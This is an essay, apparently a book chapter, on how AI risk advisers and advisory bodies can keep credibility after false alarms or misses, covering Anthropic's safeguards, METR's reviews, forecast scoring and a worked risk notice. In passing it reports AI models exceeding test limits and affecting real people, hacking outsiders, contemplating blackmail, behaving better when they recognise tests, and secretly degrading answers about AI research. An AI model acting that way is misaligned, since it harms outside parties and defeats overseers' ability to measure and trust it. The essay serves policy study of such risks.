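In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against theft and against misuse for making weapons, though it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that company policy requires the stricter standard when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, or when testers have not yet shown that it is far enough below that level. Opus 4 had done clearly better in the relevant tests than the previous model, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the standard. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that three leading developers had added safeguards for similar reasons by that November.

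"Could not rule out" can be reason enough for a precaution that costs little compared with the damage it would prevent. Safeguards that cost $50 million and would prevent $50 billion of damage are worth having if the risk of that damage is above one in a thousand. But nobody can ever completely rule out a danger, so the phrase could justify any precaution. Anthropic's policy partly avoids this problem because the test is whether a model is far enough below the danger level, but outsiders still do not learn what probability the company has in mind.

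Anthropic already had the policy when it tested Opus 4, so it was following its own rule and not reacting to a recent scandal. Law is not a good explanation either, because most such commitments were voluntary in 2025, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some into law. Anthropic was accused of raising a false alarm, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused it of doing too little.

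Critics accused Anthropic of raising a false alarm in April 2026, when it gave only selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Ziyauddin (2026) reported for the Indian news site NewsX that the computer scientist Yann LeCun called the "Mythos drama" "BS", while the network company Cisco called the model a breakthrough. Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, connects the episode with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019. He points out that several people credited on the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei, later moved to Anthropic, and describes their method as "Scare, hype, release."

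This is a serious objection, because the same document contained both the warning and the sales pitch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview calls it the company's most capable model and notes its "striking leap" in test scores. In the threshold model, useful publicity would make F, the blame for a false alarm, negative. With F = −1 and M = 9, a company does better by warning at any probability, even zero. But the threshold model covers only the announcement. A company that withholds a product also loses sales, and one interested only in publicity could have announced the danger and sold the product anyway.

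Anthropic later released a public version with safeguards. If no disaster follows, critics will say the delay was unnecessary and the company will credit its safeguards, as in the argument over Y2K. The government's request to restrict the later models makes it less likely that the warnings were pure hype, because the administration's advisers had mocked similar ones the year before.

Criticism did change one precaution. Anthropic's public model gave worse answers to some requests about AI research without telling users. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the rule so that the model would refuse such requests or pass them to a less capable model, and would tell the user either way.

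Anthropic then put off training its next leading model by six weeks, to January 2027, according to Linford (2026) in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*. It also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models could help build their successors. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so Anthropic would have reason to want a rule for everyone even if it did not fear blame. Its request therefore does not by itself show that it was trying to shift blame to Congress.

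### Louder warnings

Some advisers responded to years of dismissal by giving stronger warnings. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an Atlantic article from August 2025, found leading campaigners close to fatalism. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on AI risk for many years, said "We've run out of time" to develop adequate safeguards, and that the only thing left was to raise the alarm. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute thought that people were "two years away from something we could lose control over", a prediction that can be checked in August 2027.

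Ladish made a similar move from research to publicity. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (Philadelphia Inquirer, April 2026) describes him introducing himself to strangers in bars and airports and telling them, "I think we might all die." He had found that nobody outside the field understood its technical terms.

Much of the change in tone comes from a change in audience. For a decade, wealthy donors had paid for work to persuade universities, officials and AI companies. The movement then turned to the public, and strong language helps videos become popular. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got about 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel over 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million from one paid collaboration with a popular creator. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, had little success with a video about an experiment in which a chatbot considered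 blackmail. It reached 10 million views after Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from Anthropic's research paper.

Funding can have the same effect. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on such content, and one fellowship required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. An advocate who became less worried might lose funding, which creates a bias towards alarm unrelated to blame for past mistakes.

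Campaigners have also been blamed for violence, which is a harsher accusation than being wrong. After somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, Chris Lehane, a senior OpenAI executive, was among those who blamed the "doomers" for their inflammatory language. Critics can make this charge even when a warning is accurate, so it is likely to discourage all warnings. Jacob Coxon and Hubinger still spoke out five months later.

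### People with a job to protect

Many of the people who speak most bluntly about AI risk have no employer who might object. Ladish left Anthropic in 2022, and Kokotajlo runs his own organisation. Hinton left Google before warning the public, and Coxon spoke while leaving Anthropic. This pattern suggests that employers restrain people more than fear of a failed forecast does, though the most alarmed employees may also be the most likely to leave. Separating these explanations would require comparing what the same people said in private before and after they resigned.

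Hubinger is the obvious exception, a senior employee who publicly gave a figure for the risk of extinction and kept the job. But Anthropic has built its reputation on taking such risks seriously, so an employee probably risks less by voicing them there than at a company that mocks them.

Advisers who are independent of an employer can still face other pressures. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risked being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. Two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. If Kokotajlo is right, advisers are more likely to withhold proposals that would cost a particular company money than warnings that AI could kill everyone, which many now give freely.

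## Ways an AI advisory body can be wrong and keep its credibility

An advisory body has to keep advising after a mistake, often with the same staff and for the same government, while a researcher who resigns can speak bluntly once and accept the consequences. Several bodies now assess AI risks, and each depends on different people for its survival.

### The advisory bodies in late 2026

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, comes closest to an official assessment. The United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominate members of its advisory panel alongside national governments, and more than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), the experts had full discretion over its content. But Britain commissioned the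 report, and its secretariat works inside the UK AI Security Institute, according to the sustainable development think tank IISD. A British government that disliked the findings could decline to commission another edition, though it could not rewrite them.

The UN General Assembly set up a separate scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, serve in a personal capacity and hold office until February 2029. They must publish an assessment every year. UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes their mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political", but their appointment was political. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports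 that the United States asked for a recorded vote and that a speaker at the session objected to the breadth of the mandate.

National institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models and advise their governments. Those governments can change the institutes' names and remits, and did so in 2025.

Outside evaluators such as METR, an American non-profit, answer to no government. METR tests models and reviews the risk assessments that AI companies write about themselves. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that it takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so a company could not easily ruin it, but a company could stop giving it access.

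### METR's review of October 2026

In an August 2026 report on the risks from its own models, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess and said separately how much to trust it. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Examples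 that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

The reviewers told readers that the review was "relatively lightweight", that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing.

If one of those models had gone on to cause a catastrophe, the review would count as a false reassurance. It would have done METR less damage than the L'Aquila interview did to De Bernardinis, because METR had published the reasons it might be wrong. Such a qualification becomes hedging if it would excuse any outcome. METR's does not, because it attributes the low risk to the models' limited capabilities. That reason will weaken and eventually stop applying as the models improve, and METR publishes measurements of the improvement.

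The wording is still hard to check, because "low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has the same problem in its headings, which describe some claims as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely".

### Scoring dated probabilities

A body that gives a probability and a date lets others score it. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. A single score reveals very little, because a good forecaster will get 0.81 one time in ten on such questions.

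A body's calibration is easier to judge from a long record. If its 10% forecasts are well calibrated, about 10 out of 100 independent events will happen, usually between 7 and 13, and its average Brier score will be about 0.09. The body has been alarmist if only one happens and complacent if 20 do. Ten forecasts are far too few to tell, since a calibrated body would see no events 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

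A public record of its forecasts gives an advisory body some defence against outcome bias, because a critic who brings up one false alarm has to explain the rest of the forecasts. The best evidence for scoring comes from Chang and colleagues' tournament, in which people held accountable for their scores became more accurate. No experiment has shown that a good record protects a body's reputation after a notorious error. In Jenkins and colleagues' experiments, stating a forecast as a number reduced the loss of credibility after a miss but not after a false alarm. Publishing a record also gives opponents a list of every mistake, so a body that starts scoring itself may look worse at first than a rival that never does.

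### Forecasts of extinction

Scoring fails completely for extinction, because nobody would be left to calculate the score. Suppose three people give the chance of extinction by 2036 as 10%, 0.1% and zero, and 2036 passes. Their scores will be 0.01, 0.000001 and 0. The person who said zero gets the best score, even if the true risk was 50%. Understating the risk of extinction can therefore never worsen a forecaster's score.

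Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, raised a broader objection in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can base a probability on past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, or on a tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of extinction by AI have neither, so they rely on personal judgement, and putting a number on that judgement makes it look more exact than it is. The two also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows skill at judging tiny probabilities.

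A bare figure such as 10% can look like the result of a calculation, but replacing it with "low" or "serious" hides the uncertainty without reducing it. An advisory body can instead give the range of its members' estimates. If they run from 0.1% to 20%, the width of that range is itself useful information for a government. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, and officials need to know the range to identify such policies.

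A body can also forecast nearer events that bear on the danger and will produce a result either way. Several measurements would already support such questions:

- **Length of tasks.** Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This length was doubling every 3.6 months. Will it pass 100 hours by the end of June 2027? On the current trend it would do so in mid-June, so a forecaster who trusts the trend should give a little over 50%.
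- **Behaviour in official tests.** When the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model took actions outside the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Will the next leading model do so in more than 5% of runs?
- **Companies' own ratings.** Will Anthropic's next risk report rate the risk from misalignment above "low"?

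Scores on near-term questions can show whether an advisory body is careful and well informed, but they will not settle the argument about extinction. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of whom put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 20% and half at about 0.12%. They searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

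### Saying in advance what would change the assessment

An advisory body that says in advance what evidence would change its advice can revise its position later without seeming to retreat. Russell Alexander raised this kind of question about swine flu vaccine in 1976. When Daniel Kokotajlo moved his AI forecasts later, newspapers treated the change as an embarrassment. That would have been harder if he had announced beforehand which test results would move the date, and by how much. The evidence for this measure comes from cases like these, since nobody has tested it in an experiment.

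An independent party needs to judge whether a warning threshold set in advance has been crossed. Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for models that could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Two careful groups with access to much of the same evidence could not settle whether the warning should have been triggered.

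Companies can also game their triggers. Anthropic revised this threshold between its two risk reports of 2026. The latest version of its safety policy also dropped commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin raised this change and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied that the company needed flexibility. A trigger that its owner can move at will gives outsiders little assurance, though flexibility is a fair reason to amend a badly written rule.

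The measurements can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning models do too well on them for the tests to show further progress. The company also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and so behave better in them than elsewhere. An advisory body can reduce these problems by using several triggers, having someone other than the developer take the measurements, and publishing its reasons before it changes a trigger.

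### Tying precautions to capabilities instead of dates

An adviser who recommends a precaution "before any model can do X" rather than "by 2027" won't look foolish if the danger arrives in 2031, because the advice holds whenever X arrives. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 followed this kind of rule.

An advisory body that sets its capability trigger at the dangerous level will warn too late, because precautions take time. Suppose a precaution becomes necessary when models can complete 100-hour tasks, and takes a year to put in place. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). Work on the precaution should therefore start when models can complete tasks of about 10 hours, a level that public models have already passed.

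The body can also choose the wrong trigger, as The Future Society did in 2023 when it set its computation limit too low. Undated advice has no deadline by which people can judge it wrong, so a body that uses capability triggers should also publish a dated forecast of when models will reach them. The precautions still make sense if that forecast is wrong.

### Separating the assessment from the decision

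A body that only assesses risk doesn't have to defend the precautions a government chooses. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, doesn't endorse any policy. In 2015, Italy's Supreme Court made a similar distinction between assessing risk and choosing precautions.

The 2013 evacuation in the Garfagnana is the best evidence of the harm that unexplained technical advice can do, because mayors received a technical note and nobody told them what to do with it. Policymakers facing the "evidence dilemma" described in Bengio's report have a milder version of the same problem.

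An advisory body can help ministers choose safeguards while leaving the decision to them. Alongside its estimate of the risk, it can publish the probability above which each possible safeguard would be worth its cost, while ministers decide how much they value what the safeguard would protect. Somebody must still estimate the harm, and people who dislike the result will attack that estimate.

### Publishing dissent

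UN News' *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres* (2026) predicted that a panel as large and diverse as the UN's might struggle to reach consensus. The panel may not need consensus. Suppose 30 of its members put the chance of a disaster at 2% and the other ten put it at 20%. The median is 2% and the average is 6.5%. A government that would act if the chance were 5% would act on the average but not on the median, so whoever chose the summary would in effect have made the decision. Publishing all 40 estimates avoids this.

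Publishing members' separate estimates weakens their incentive to conform to one another's views, because they no longer need to agree on one sentence. The best historical evidence is from 1976, when the US government's flu advisers kept their widely differing estimates to themselves.

Dissent makes it easy for a minister or lobbyist to quote whichever expert suits them. It can also expose the dissenter. Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity, but Minkara, of the UN's Washington office, notes that some come from governments and the private sector. A member worried about an employer's reaction might give a more candid estimate if the panel published estimates without names and let individuals choose whether to sign a minority statement.

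### Judging the method

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. No catastrophe followed, so someone judging by results would have been satisfied. METR (2026) reached the same conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed on this evidence alone. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests.

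Reviewing an adviser's reasoning can expose a bad argument before it does harm, and can clear an adviser whose argument was sound but whose prediction was wrong. It is most useful for rare events, where forecasting scores take too long to accumulate.

Reviewers can judge only the evidence they see, and they may not be able to publish all of it. Anthropic gave METR much greater access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers could not repeat its assessment and had to trust its judgement. An advisory body that fears such reviews may also write for its reviewers, which would make its advice longer and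 more cautious but no better.

### Protection from prosecution and dismissal

The threshold model suggests that protection from blame should cover both false alarms and misses. An adviser who suffers 1 unit of blame for a false alarm and 9 for a miss warns when the probability of harm reaches 10%. If protection halves only the blame for false alarms, the threshold falls to 0.5/9.5, or about 5%, and the adviser becomes overcautious. If it halves only the blame for misses, the threshold rises to 1/5.5, or about 18%. Halving both leaves the threshold at 10% and gives the adviser less reason to resign or stay silent.

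A 1946 convention may already protect members of the UN panel. It gives experts on missions for the UN immunity from legal action over what they say or write in that work. If it covers the panel, members are much safer than the seven men convicted over L'Aquila were. Their three-year terms also make them harder to remove than David Sencer was from the CDC. But a member who hopes for a second term may grow more cautious in 2028, which a single longer term would avoid.

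An outside evaluator can lose its access, much as an adviser can be dismissed. In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed evaluators such as METR inside Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors whom governments place in banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because Anthropic can end its access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot expel its supervisor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it.

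Gyges is right about authority, and only a law could fix that. But METR published two reviews critical of Anthropic in the following two months, so its dependence had not silenced it. Its terms also improved. Anthropic could veto the October review, but in the November assessments it could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers when a redaction mattered.

Protecting advisers from prosecution can also protect those who give bad advice. Making an exception for carelessness would weaken the protection too much, because prosecutors can allege carelessness after any disaster, as they did in Italy. A better rule would protect advisers from prosecution for honest errors, including careless ones, but not for deliberate falsehoods or hidden conflicts of interest. The body could still publicly criticise a careless member or decline to reappoint them, though bereaved families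 may reasonably find that too little.

### Reviewing false alarms and misses alike

Governments usually order inquiries after disasters. An advisory body that expects an inquiry only when it misses a disaster has a reason to warn too often. Outsiders reviewed both the World Health Organization's swine flu declaration and its late Ebola alarm, but the reviews were five years apart and had different chairs, so each concentrated on one error.

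The UK AI Security Institute set a useful example in August 2026 by publishing a report on an accident in its own testing. It had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice then, and Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations. The institute has since ended the practice. An advisory body can be just as open about a missed forecast, even when the account is embarrassing.

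An advisory body that reviews only its errors will miss bad judgements that turned out right by luck. If it gives each of 40 events a 10% chance and four of them happen, it could review those four forecasts and another four chosen at random from the remaining 36. Reviewers would judge the reasoning before learning the outcome. This would take staff time, and reviewers would often guess the outcome anyway.

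### A worked notice

The following notice combines these measures. The danger resembles incidents that have already occurred on a smaller scale, but all the figures are invented.

| Part of the notice | Text |
|---|---|
| Danger | An AI agent, acting outside its instructions, interrupts a hospital, power or water service for at least 10,000 people for 24 hours or more |
| Level | 2 of 4 (prepare) |
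| Probability and date | 10% between 1 January and 31 December 2027; members' estimates range from 3% to 25% |
| Assumption | Operators keep their present rules on what AI agents may do |
| Evidence that would raise the level | An agent enters the control system of any such service, or breaks the rules in more than 10% of runs of an agreed offline test |
| Evidence that would lower it | Six months with no confirmed break-in by an agent anywhere, and rule-breaking in under 1% of test runs |
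| For ministers to decide | Separate, monitored accounts for agents would cost £20 million and prevent about £500 million of harm, so they are worth having above 4% |
| Review | Every three months, and within 60 days of the event or the end of 2027; three outsiders decide whether an event counts |

If 2027 passes quietly, the body might publish this:

> We gave a 10% chance of a serious interruption in 2027 and none occurred. Our score is 0.01. The member who said 3% scored 0.0009, and the member who said 25% scored 0.0625. Most operators kept their old rules, so we cannot claim that our warning prevented anything. We have now given 48 events a 10% chance, and five have happened.

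If the event happens, it might publish this instead:

> On 3 October an agent shut down a hospital network for 31 hours. In January we had put the chance of such an event at 10%. In July, after an agent entered a water company's control system, we raised it to 25% and moved to level 3. Our scores are 0.81 for the January figure and 0.56 for the July one. Both times we thought the event would probably not happen. Reviewers will examine whether the July evidence called for a higher figure. Ministers had our estimate for separate accounts but did not require them.

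The notice was a false alarm in the first case and a correct warning in the second, but the January text needs no reinterpretation in either. Ministers would probably dislike the last sentence of the second statement, and a body that depends on them for its budget might leave it out. Agreeing on the form of the review in January, before anyone knows whom it will embarrass, would make the sentence harder to omit.

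The phrase "acting outside its instructions" would probably cause the most trouble in the notice. After incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence that the model had bad aims, but later retreated from this claim. After a real interruption, the developer would have the same reason to blame human error, while an advisory body eager to be proved right would have a reason to blame the agent. The notice therefore leaves the decision to outsiders, who would need access to the company's records.
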